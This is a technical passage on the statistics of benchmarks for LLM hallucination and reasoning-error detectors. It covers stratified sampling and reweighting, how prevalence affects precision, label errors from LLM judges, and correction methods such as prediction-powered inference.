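### The weighted estimate and its standard error

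A builder who uses equal groups can still estimate recall on the natural mix by weighting each type by its natural share. Let $W_h$ be the natural share of type $h$, $r_h$ the detector's true recall on that type, $\hat r_h$ its measured recall and $n_h$ the number of errors sampled. The estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{R} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat r_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h}$$

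The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. The next table gives detector A's standard errors for three ways of dividing 600 errors.

| Arithmetic / factual / logical errors sampled | Standard error of logical recall | Standard error of overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 420 / 150 / 30 (natural) | 7.3 points | 1.5 points |
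| 200 / 200 / 200 (equal) | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 300 / 200 / 100 (compromise) | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |

Equal groups make logical recall much more precise and the overall score slightly less precise. The overall score loses precision because it depends mostly on arithmetic errors, and the sample now contains fewer than half as many of them. The compromise keeps the overall standard error at 1.5 points and still nearly halves the standard error for logical recall. A compromise like this is probably better than strictly equal groups for most builders.

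These formulas assume that the errors are independent. The true standard errors will be larger if many traces answer the same question or come from the same model. This is a particular risk for rare error types, since 200 logical errors might come from only a few dozen questions.

Results for TRIVIA+, the set of answers based on reference documents, show how a small group can make a difference in detection rates hard to establish. Chen and colleagues compared detection rates for answers that contradicted the documents and answers that made claims the documents didn't mention. SelfCheckGPT with Claude caught 74.6% of the first group and 59.3% of the second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The percentages they report for six detectors are all consistent with groups of 197 and 27 answers, respectively. If the 224 answers had been split evenly, the standard error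 of the difference would have been about 6 points instead of 10, and the same 15-point gap would have been significant.

Reweighting also requires the natural shares. A two-stage design supplies them, because the builder can count the types in the original pool. If the pool has $N$ errors, uncertainty about the shares adds roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_h W_h\,(r_h - R)^2$$

to the variance, where $R$ is the true overall recall. With 4,000 errors in the pool, this has almost no effect on detector A's standard error, provided that the types in the pool are correct.

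A benchmark containing only injected errors doesn't show how often each type occurs naturally, because its builder chose how many of each to write. To reweight PRMBench's scores by natural frequency, someone would have to classify natural errors into the same categories and count them. The natural errors collected for FG-PRM don't provide these frequencies either, because the experts picked 50 solutions for each type.

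A builder can check whether a ranking is likely to hold without knowing the exact share of each error type. In the example, A has higher overall recall than B until logical errors make up about 19% of the total, if the ratio of arithmetic to factual errors stays the same. Someone who is confident that the true share of logical errors is below 10% can therefore choose A for overall recall.

### Prevalence and precision

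Balancing faulty and sound traces causes a different problem, because it changes precision. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of faulty traces, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate on sound traces, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a precision of 89% on a benchmark where half the traces are faulty. If only 1.7% are faulty, which is the hallucination rate that the *HalluPeer* annotators found in real peer reviews, its precision falls to 12%, and about seven of every eight flags are false alarms. A developer who relied on the benchmark figure would greatly overestimate the detector's precision at that rate.

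*Reasoning Jury* avoids this by following Hard2Verify and using Balanced F1. This metric combines recall and specificity, so it does not depend on prevalence, but it still depends on the mix of error types. If detectors A and B both had a specificity of 90%, A would score 84 on the natural mix and 70 with equal groups, while B would score 79 on both. The ranking would therefore reverse, as it does for recall.

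The precision formula also assumes that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same when prevalence changes. That assumption can fail if developers train the detector on an unusual mix of examples with and without hallucinations. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations, and found that it predicted too many in question-answering sets where hallucinations were less common. A detector trained on summaries with few hallucinations predicted too few. Neither test used reasoning traces, but a detector trained on a balanced set of traces could make the same kind of error.

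Prevalence can also be hard to separate from the choice of questions. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense multiple-choice questions, 74% of open-domain questions and 93% of questions designed to invite misconceptions. The detectors' average AUC was 0.66, 0.55 and 0.60 respectively. The paper attributes the differences in AUC partly to the hallucination rates, but differences between the questions are a more likely cause, because randomly adding or removing hallucinated items does not by itself change AUC.

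### Why false alarms have no type

A benchmark builder can measure recall for each error type directly, but computing precision for each type requires an extra rule because a false alarm on a sound trace has no error type.

Suppose a benchmark tests detector A on 200 errors of each type and 600 sound traces. The detector catches 180 arithmetic, 120 factual and 40 logical errors, and raises 60 false alarms. Its precision on each type depends on how the benchmark's builder assigns the false alarms to the types.

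| Rule for the 60 false alarms | Arithmetic | Factual | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 60 against every type | 75% | 67% | 40% |
| Divide them equally, 20 per type | 90% | 86% | 67% |
| Divide them in proportion to the errors caught | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The detector's output is the same in every row. Under the last rule, every type has the same precision whatever the detector does, so the figures give no information about types.

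If a detector names the type of each error it reports, the builder can assign each false alarm to the type named. Both detectors in the optimization study name a type, so Li and colleagues can give an F1 for each category. This score measures whether the detector names the type correctly as well as whether it finds the error. If a detector notices an arithmetic error but calls it logical, that counts as a miss for arithmetic and a false alarm for logic. A detector that answers only "faulty" or "sound" can't be given an F1 for each type without an arbitrary rule for assigning its false alarms to types. For those detectors, a builder should report recall for each type and a single false-alarm rate on sound traces.

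### When an LLM assigns the provisional types

Some provisional types are wrong, and these mistakes distort rare groups the most. Suppose 5% of a pool of 4,000 errors are logical, and an LLM recognises 80% of these but wrongly labels 5% of the other errors as logical. The "logical" group then contains 160 of the 200 logical errors and 190 errors of other types, so only 46% of the group is logical.

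This contamination can hide a detector's weakness on the error type that the group was meant to test. Detector A catches 20% of logical errors and about 82% of other errors, if the others keep their natural mix. It would catch about 54% of the contaminated group, so a reader would conclude that A is mediocre at finding logical errors rather than poor.

Keeping other errors out of the logical group improves its purity more than recognising more of the logical errors. If the LLM recognised every logical error but also labelled 5% of the other errors as logical, only 51% of the group would be logical errors. That share would rise to 81% if it recognised 80% of the logical errors and mislabelled only 1% of the others. A builder could therefore put an error in a rare group only when two different models assign it to that group, though this will not help if the models make the same mistakes.

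People can also correct the types after the second stage. If the builder draws 200 traces from the provisional logical group, about 91 will contain logical errors. Keeping only those gives a group containing only logical errors, but it leaves out the 40 that the LLM assigned to other groups. Those may be the hardest to recognise, and an LLM-based detector may miss them for the same reason.

To include them, the builder has to check traces from the other groups and weight each trace by the number it represents in the pool. If people check 400 of the other 3,650 errors, they will find about four logical ones. Each represents about nine errors in the pool, while a trace from the provisional logical group represents fewer than two. The four traces would therefore carry about a fifth of the weight in the estimate of logical recall, and catching or missing one more of them would change the estimate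 by four or five points.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends having people rate fewer items from groups where the LLM predicts human ratings well, and more from groups where it predicts them badly. This saves the most human rating when the LLM's reliability differs a lot between groups. For error types, it would mean using more of the human checks on rare or ambiguous groups.

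The assumed 80% recognition rate may also be optimistic. The judge in the industrial audit missed most of the logical errors. In RSHBench, GPT-5.2 assigned noticeably more logical errors than the other two judges for the same responses. The size and contents of a provisional group can therefore depend heavily on which LLM does the sorting. A builder should measure that LLM's accuracy for each error type on a small human-labelled sample before setting quotas.

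### When only the rare types are injected

Benchmark builders who can't find enough natural errors of a rare type may inject them. As Belikova and Rykov note, injected errors may carry artifacts of how they were made. The problem is worse if only the rare types are injected, because an error's type is then correlated with whether it was injected.

| Type | Natural errors | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|
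| Arithmetic | 200 | 0 |
| Factual | 200 | 0 |
| Logical | 0 | 200 |

Suppose detector A catches 60% of the logical errors in this set. It might be better at detecting logical errors than we would expect from its 20% on natural errors, or it might be recognising the style of the model that edited the traces. No statistical adjustment can separate the two explanations, because the set contains no natural logical errors and no injected errors of other types.

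The builder can also fill some of the empty cells by injecting arithmetic errors. If the detector finds injected arithmetic errors much more easily than natural ones, it is probably picking up traces of the editing. But this comparison can't simply be applied to logic errors, because some edits are easier to notice than others. The detector trained on MedPRMBench, for example, found altered numbers much more often than missing prerequisites.

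Natural logical errors give a more direct test, and the builder doesn't need many. With 30 of them, the standard error of A's recall would be about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 20% from 60%. The builder could also have the editing model reword some sound steps without changing their meaning. A detector that flags the reworded steps much more often than untouched ones is reacting to the wording.

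Li and colleagues avoid the confound by scoring 484 clean items, 1,266 injected errors and the natural outputs separately, so an advantage in spotting injected errors can't raise the score on the natural outputs. OptArgus reported no errors on 85% of the clean items, compared with 48% for the one-agent detector. On the injected errors, OptArgus's first diagnosis gave the right category 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the one-agent detector.

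### Filters that enrich the sample

Builders can also save labelling time by choosing items likely to be faulty. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions where a commercial model's answer had a ROUGE similarity below 0.1 to the reference answer. About 35% of the answers they collected from that model and two others were hallucinated.

The filter was poor at identifying the commercial model's errors. Only 18% of that model's answers in the final set were hallucinated, compared with 41% and 43% for the other two models. Many of its low-similarity answers were therefore correct but worded differently from the reference. The 35% rate reflects the choice of models and questions as well as the filter, so it doesn't show how often any of the three models normally hallucinates.

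A filter can also change which errors enter the benchmark. If the reference is "Sputnik 1 flew in 1957" and the model answers "Sputnik 1 flew in 1958", four of the five words match, so the ROUGE-L similarity is 0.8 and the filter would discard the question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may leave subtle hallucinations of this kind under-represented.

To check for bias, Chen and colleagues divided the test answers into those with a similarity below 0.01 and those between 0.01 and 0.1. The AUC of a fine-tuned detector was 0.775 in the first group and 0.723 in the second. SelfCheckGPT's AUC was 0.791 and 0.772 with Claude, and 0.722 in both groups with a GPT model. They conclude that the filter does not seem to favour hallucinations that are easy to detect.

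The check does not fully support that conclusion, because both groups passed the filter and the comparison therefore contains none of the high-similarity errors the filter excluded. Two of the three detectors did slightly worse in the group with higher similarity, and they might do even worse on a wrong date in an otherwise matching sentence. The small differences show only that performance is fairly stable below 0.1.

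A builder can get more errors into a sample by drawing more items from risky groups and some from every other group. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) did this for machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of LLMs labelled 3,000 translations and found major errors in 6.9%. About 140 of the 207 major errors came from the 500 translations that had looked riskiest. Weighting each group by its size in the full collection gave an estimated true rate of 2.9%.

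Weighting can't make a similar correction to the published TRIVIA+ set, because errors in answers above the 0.1 cut-off had no chance of selection. Labelling a few hundred of those answers, chosen at random, would show how common such errors are and whether detectors miss them more often.

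## How label errors change a detector's score, and what a small human sample can correct

A builder can sample traces carefully and still mislabel some of them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, those same errors can lower one detector's score and raise another's.

### One detector, two scores

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 traces, of which 300 are faulty. An LLM judge labels them with 90% sensitivity and specificity, so it misses 30 faulty traces and wrongly labels 70 sound ones as faulty. A detector has 80% sensitivity and specificity. The table compares a case where the detector's errors are independent of the judge's with a case where the detector repeats all of the judge's errors and adds some of its own. All the numbers are invented.

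| True state | Judge's label | Traces | Flagged if errors are independent | Flagged if the detector repeats the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | 270 | 216 | 240 |
| Faulty | Sound | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Sound | Faulty | 70 | 14 | 70 |
| Sound | Sound | 630 | 126 | 70 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 380 | 380 |

In both cases the detector flags 240 of the 300 faulty traces and 140 of the 700 sound ones, so its true performance is the same. But the builder has only the judge's labels, which mark 340 traces as faulty and 660 as sound. With independent errors, the detector flags 230 of the 340 and passes 510 of the 660, for an apparent sensitivity of 68% and specificity of 77%. With repeated errors, it flags 310 and passes 590, for an apparent sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 89%.

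A short formula covers both cases. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, and $r$ the share of those wrong labels on which the detector makes the same mistake. When there are only two possible labels,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + e\,(2r-1)$$

When a label is wrong, the detector loses a point if its verdict was right and gains an undeserved point if its verdict was wrong too. The label error rate $e$ limits how far the score can move, and $r$, the share of wrong labels that the detector repeats, determines the direction. The score is too high if $r$ is above 0.5 and too low if it is below. In the example, $e$ is 0.1 and the true accuracy is 80%. If the label errors are independent of the detector's errors, $r$ equals the detector's own error rate, 0.2, and the measured accuracy is 74%. If $r$ is 1, the measured accuracy is 90%.

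A perfect detector would also score 90% on this benchmark, because it would disagree with all 100 wrong labels. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a perfect detector from one that is wrong on a fifth of the traces but shares the judge's mistakes. A detector with a true accuracy of 85% and errors independent of the judge's would score 78%, even though it is more accurate than the detector that shares the judge's mistakes and scores 90%.

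When the task is to find the first faulty step, a detector gets less undeserved credit for sharing a judge's errors, because both can be wrong about the position without choosing the same step.

### The test on TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on TRIVIA+'s retrieval-based answers, which are not reasoning traces. They scored the same detectors against the human labels and against four deliberately noisy versions of them. One version used an LLM judge's verdicts, and another flipped labels at random. The other two replaced some final labels with those of annotators who had disagreed. In one, the researchers picked annotators at random and used all their dissenting labels. In the other, they substituted individual dissenting labels.

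The table shows results for a few-shot detector, an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt. The last column comes from applying the formula above to the accuracies, treating the human labels as correct. It does not appear in the paper.

| Test labels | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong labels that the detector repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.738 | 0.692 | – |
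| LLM judge | 25% | 0.930 | 0.929 | 88% |
| Dissenting annotators | 15% | 0.716 | 0.682 | 43% |
| Dissenting single labels | 15% | 0.684 | 0.636 | 32% |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.656 | 0.613 | 23% |

The labels with the most errors gave the highest score. Chen and colleagues report 15% noise in every version but also say that the judge's labels are only 74.9% accurate. The 74.9% figure must apply here, because accuracy could not have risen by 19 points if only 15% of the labels were wrong.

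The judge and the few-shot detector are extremely similar, because the detector's prompt is the judge's prompt plus the examples. The F1 of 0.929 therefore reflects how little the examples changed the judge's verdicts more than how well the detector finds hallucinations. Dissenting labels lowered the detector's score less than random flips did, probably because they fall on ambiguous answers, where the detector is also more likely to be wrong. With random flips, accuracy was close to the 0.667 that the formula predicts for independent errors.

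F1 also tends to rise with the share of answers labelled as hallucinated. The judge marked about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, calculated from its precision and recall, while the annotators marked 35%. SelfCheckGPT's F1 rose from 0.675 on the human labels to 0.763 on the judge's, although its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.757 to 0.747. Chen and colleagues also chose SelfCheckGPT's threshold to maximise F1 on the test set, which may have added to the gain.

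Wrong labels did less harm in training. The fine-tuned detector scored an F1 of 0.643 on human test labels when it trained on the judge's labels, down from 0.663, and 0.631 when it trained on randomly flipped labels.

### When a new label source changes the ranking

Label errors can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores, because some detectors share the label source's errors more than others do. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows this by comparing detectors on short answers to factual questions, first with labels from ROUGE-L (an answer scoring below 0.3 counts as hallucinated) and then with labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The next table gives each detector's average AUC over three question sets for answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and its correlation with answer length.

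| Detector | What it measures | AUC, ROUGE-L labels | AUC, judge labels | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Effective number of dimensions in the model's internal representations | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.76 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of the representations of several answers | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across several answers | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.44 |
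| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own wording | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.84 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Uncertainty over several answers, adjusted for length | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.31 |
| LogDet | Spread of the representations within one answer | 0.545 | 0.520 | −0.19 |

Changing the labels moved eRank from first place to fourth and semantic entropy from third to first. On Mistral-7B's answers to one question set, perplexity's score as a detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, which is still large.

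Answer length explains part of this. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE-L threshold, even when they were correct. A detector that responds to length would flag the same answers, and those flags would count as correct. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, the measured AUC on one question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

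But length can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity had the highest correlation with length on Llama's answers, yet its AUC hardly changed. Length is also a real, if crude, sign of hallucination. In a separate run with example answers in the prompt, just the average length of several answers reached an AUC of 0.72 against the judge's labels. The examples also made Llama's answers easier for ROUGE-L to label, and eRank's AUC differed by only three points between the two sets of labels.

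The ranking under the judge's labels may also be wrong. Three people checked 200 answers, selected to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The judge found 96% of the hallucinations, but about a quarter of the answers it flagged were correct. Including these disagreements probably made both methods look worse than they would on typical answers.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found that rankings also change from one dataset to another. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, beat GPT-4 on two of the three dialogue sets in the Begin benchmark, with a weighted F1 score of 0.83 against GPT-4's 0.77 on one of them. On HaluEval's dialogue set, Critic scored 0.49 and GPT-4 scored 0.74. The datasets differ in their items as well as their labels, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the label source.

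Their results show how agreement between metrics can mislead. On two of the Begin sets, two metrics matched each other's correct verdicts more than 80% of the time, but only because both classified every response as a hallucination and most responses were hallucinations.

All of this evidence comes from question answering and dialogue. On reasoning traces, rollout labels seem especially likely to cause the same problem, because they tend to mark sound steps as wrong when the question is hard. A detector that only recognised hard questions would make the same errors as the labels, which would inflate its score.

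### Correcting the faulty rate from known error rates

The simplest quantity to correct is the share of traces that are faulty. In the worked example the judge reports 34%, and the truth is 30%. If the builder knows the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen, originally for medical screening tests, recovers the true share $\theta$ from the judge's share $\hat p$:

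$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.34 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.30$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. They estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a set of items with both human and judge labels, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ judged traces, and $m_1$ faulty and $m_0$ sound traces in the human-labelled set, the variance is approximately

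$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The denominator is the square of Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A low $J$ makes the correction unstable because the correction divides every sampling error by $J$. On Hard2Verify's proof steps, GPT-5 has a $J$ of about 0.73 and GPT-4.1 has a $J$ of 0.12, so correcting their scores would multiply sampling errors by 1.4 and eight, respectively.

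The correction also depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on every group of traces. Suppose a builder compares two models, and the judge catches 90% of the first model's faults but only 70% of the second's, with a specificity of 90% for both. The first model's traces are faulty 30% of the time and the second's 33%. The judge flags 34% of the first model's traces and about 30% of the second's. If the builder corrects both using the first model's error rates, the estimates are 30% and 25%. The correction widens the second model's false lead from about four points to about five.

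Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. The test compared two small models on multiple-choice questions and applied error rates measured on one model to both. In biology, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, and the corrected comparison gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with confidence intervals, before sharing error rates between them. If the interval for the difference in $J$ includes zero, that doesn't prove sharing is safe, since a small sample can easily hide a real difference.

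### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. If $f_i$ is the judge's label for trace $i$ (1 for faulty, 0 for sound) and $Y_i$ the human label, the estimate from $N$ judged traces and a random subset $S$ of $n$ human-labelled ones is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}\,(Y_j - f_j)$$

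Suppose the judge labels 5,000 traces with the error rates from the worked example, and people label 300. On average, the 300 will include 9 faulty traces that the judge missed and 21 sound ones that it wrongly flagged. The mean human-minus-judge difference is (9 − 21)/300, or −0.04. Adding this to 0.34, the share of traces the judge flags as faulty, gives a corrected estimate of 0.30.

The standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the 300 human labels alone. The judge's mean barely varies because it covers so many traces, and the human-minus-judge difference varies less than the human labels do because it is zero on 90% of traces.

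Using the judge can also make the estimate less precise. On TRIVIA+, the LLM judge was wrong about a quarter of the time. With 5,000 answers and 300 human labels, its error rates would give a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.7 from the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms of the formula. The best weight depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones, and is zero if they don't predict them at all. With the best weight, the standard error for TRIVIA+ would fall to 2.4 points. For the judge in the worked example, the best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.7.

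If the judge's error rates stay the same, a correction based on them still works when the share of faulty traces changes, but subtracting a fixed difference does not. Suppose only 10% of the next batch is faulty, so the judge reports 18%. The formula using error rates gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, or 10%, while subtracting the old four-point difference gives 14%. Lee and colleagues claim this advantage for their method, but it has a larger standard error when the population hasn't changed. Prediction-powered inference requires a fresh human sample for each new population.

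### Sampling by the judge's verdict

A builder can also use the judge's verdicts to decide which traces people read. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the items into groups, apply the correction within each, and combine the results using each group's share $w_k$ of the population:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_k w_k\left[\lambda_k\,\bar f_{k,\text{all}} + \big(\bar Y_{k,S} - \lambda_k\,\bar f_{k,S}\big)\right]$$

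Here $\bar f_{k,\text{all}}$ is the judge's mean over every item in group $k$, and the terms marked $S$ are means over the human-labelled items. Each group has its own weight $\lambda_k$, so the estimate can rely on the judge where it is accurate and mostly ignore it elsewhere. The best number of human labels for a group is proportional to $w_k$ times the standard deviation of $Y - \lambda_k f$ in that group, so large groups and groups where the judge's errors vary more need more labels.

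They tested the method on three datasets, dividing the examples into ten groups by the automatic rater's scores. On Seahorse, they estimated how often summaries are fully supported by their source documents. With the method, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 human ratings would have given alone. In a simulation where the groups did not differ, dividing the examples into groups brought no gain.

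When the judge gives only two verdicts, the estimate is simpler to compute if the traces are split into those it flagged and those it passed. Every trace in a group then has the same $f$, so the judge's terms cancel and leave a weighted average of the human labels. In the worked example, people read 102 flagged traces and 198 passed ones, in proportion to the size of each group, and the estimate is as precise as the one from PPI++.

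| Method, with 5,000 judged traces and 300 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.6 points |
| Correction from estimated error rates | 2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.9 points |
| PPI++, with the best weight | 1.7 points |
| Human labels in proportion from flagged and passed traces | 1.7 points |

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same on real data. They took datasets where people had already labelled every item, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the items each method selected. Once they had sampled in proportion from ten score groups, the best of the fixed corrections they tried reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. The further reduction was small because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. They recommend starting with the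 weighted human average.

More elaborate designs gave mixed results. Concentrating labels where the judge seemed uncertain sometimes helped a lot, but it increased the error when human labels varied among items the judge scored confidently. Liu and colleagues also used a pilot sample to set the quotas and limited how far the quotas could move. This lowered the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preference data. Even for the 19 systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

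### Correcting a detector's sensitivity

A detector's sensitivity is harder to correct than the faulty rate because the correction depends on how far the detector's errors overlap with the judge's, as well as on the judge's error rates. In the worked example where the detector repeats every one of the judge's errors, a correction that assumed the two sets of errors were independent would put the detector's sensitivity at 113%. The builder could tell from this impossible figure that the assumption was false, but a smaller overlap could produce a wrong figure that looks plausible.

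The human sample solves this, because it shows what the detector did on the traces that the judge mislabelled. Fisch and colleagues test their method only on means, but sensitivity is a ratio of two means: the share of traces that are both faulty and flagged, divided by the share that are faulty. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the detector flags trace $i$ and 0 otherwise. Correcting the top and bottom separately gives

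$$\hat s = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} D_j (Y_j - f_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(Y_j - f_j)}$$

The expected values are (0.31 − 0.07)/(0.34 − 0.04) when the detector repeats the judge's errors and (0.23 + 0.01)/(0.34 − 0.04) when its errors are independent of the judge's. Both equal 80%, the true figure.

The 300 human labels alone, which include about 90 faulty traces, would give a standard error of 4.2 points. The formula lowers it to 2.9 points if the detector repeats the judge's errors, but only to 4.0 if the errors are independent. Choosing the best weight for the judge lowers the 4.0 to 3.1. Even with these gains, a builder who needs to distinguish two detectors a few points apart will need more than 300 labels.

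A more efficient way to compare two detectors is to have people label only traces on which the detectors disagree. When both give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the trace does not affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 5,000 traces, and one detector is right on 600 of these. That detector is then four percentage points more accurate overall. Labelling 300 randomly chosen disagreements estimates this gap with a standard error of about 1.1 points. With 300 traces drawn at random from the whole set, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, because only about 60 of them would be disagreements.

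Liu and colleagues found that methods with lower error on each system's score did not always pick the best system more often. A ranking depends on the differences between scores, so a builder who mainly wants a ranking should plan the human sample to estimate those differences accurately.

### Rare error types

The same formulas work for one error type at a time if both people and the judge label error types, but rare types still need many labels. If logical errors occur in 1.5% of traces, or 75 of the 5,000, a random sample of 300 would contain only four or five of them.

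Sampling by the judge's verdict helps to find more logical errors, but it can make a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose the judge recognises 60 of the 75 logical errors and wrongly gives that label to 49 other traces. The builder has people read 100 of these 109 traces and 200 of the remaining 4,891. The 4,891 include the 15 logical errors that the judge missed, and there is about a 54% chance that none of them is in the sample of 200. If none is, the weighted estimate would be about 1.2% instead of 1.5%, with a calculated standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points, and the builder would report a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

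Fisch and colleagues note that the guarantees for their intervals hold only as samples grow large, and a group in which people have found no errors is far from meeting that condition. A builder can use an exact binomial interval for such a group instead. With no logical errors in 200 traces, the 95% upper limit is about 1.8%, so the judge could have missed nearly 90 logical errors. This result is much less precise than 1.2% give or take 0.2, but it doesn't understate the uncertainty. To narrow the interval, people have to read more of the traces that the judge passed.

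### What the human sample has to be

All of these corrections require people to label a random sample, or one whose selection probabilities the builder knows. If they check only the traces that the judge flagged, which contain most of the faults, they will find the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. In the worked example, 70 of the 340 flagged traces are sound, so the mean human-minus-judge difference among them is −0.21. Applying that difference to the whole set would give a faulty rate of 13%, when the true rate is 30%. Annotators also bias the sample if they skip traces they find too long or too hard.

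The human labels must also measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure, because the correction moves the judge's result towards the annotators' decisions. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge with an unsuitable definition errs mostly in one direction, and a human sample can remove that bias. But if the annotators use the same unsuitable definition, the correction will reproduce their results, with a small standard error that could give false reassurance.

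Annotators who understand the definition still make mistakes. If they overlook a tenth of the faulty traces in the worked example, the corrected rate will settle at 27%, however many traces they label. On TRIVIA+, individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after two rounds of training. Chen and colleagues therefore combined several votes per sentence, but on answers with three independent votes, Fleiss's kappa was only 0.46. The "clean" labels in their experiment must contain some errors, and the few-shot detector's F1 of 0.692 is measured against them. The formula for wrong labels also implies that even the score on human labels is too high if the detector tends to miss the same subtle hallucinations as the annotators.

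A builder with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more traces and more careful labels. Having three people read each of 100 traces, instead of one person read each of 300, raises the standard error from 2.6 points to 4.6 when human labels are used alone. The smaller sample is justified only if single readers are biased by more than a few points and the extra readers would remove that bias. A small pilot in which several people label the same traces, then settle their disagreements by checking the evidence, would show whether sampling error or reader bias is the larger problem.
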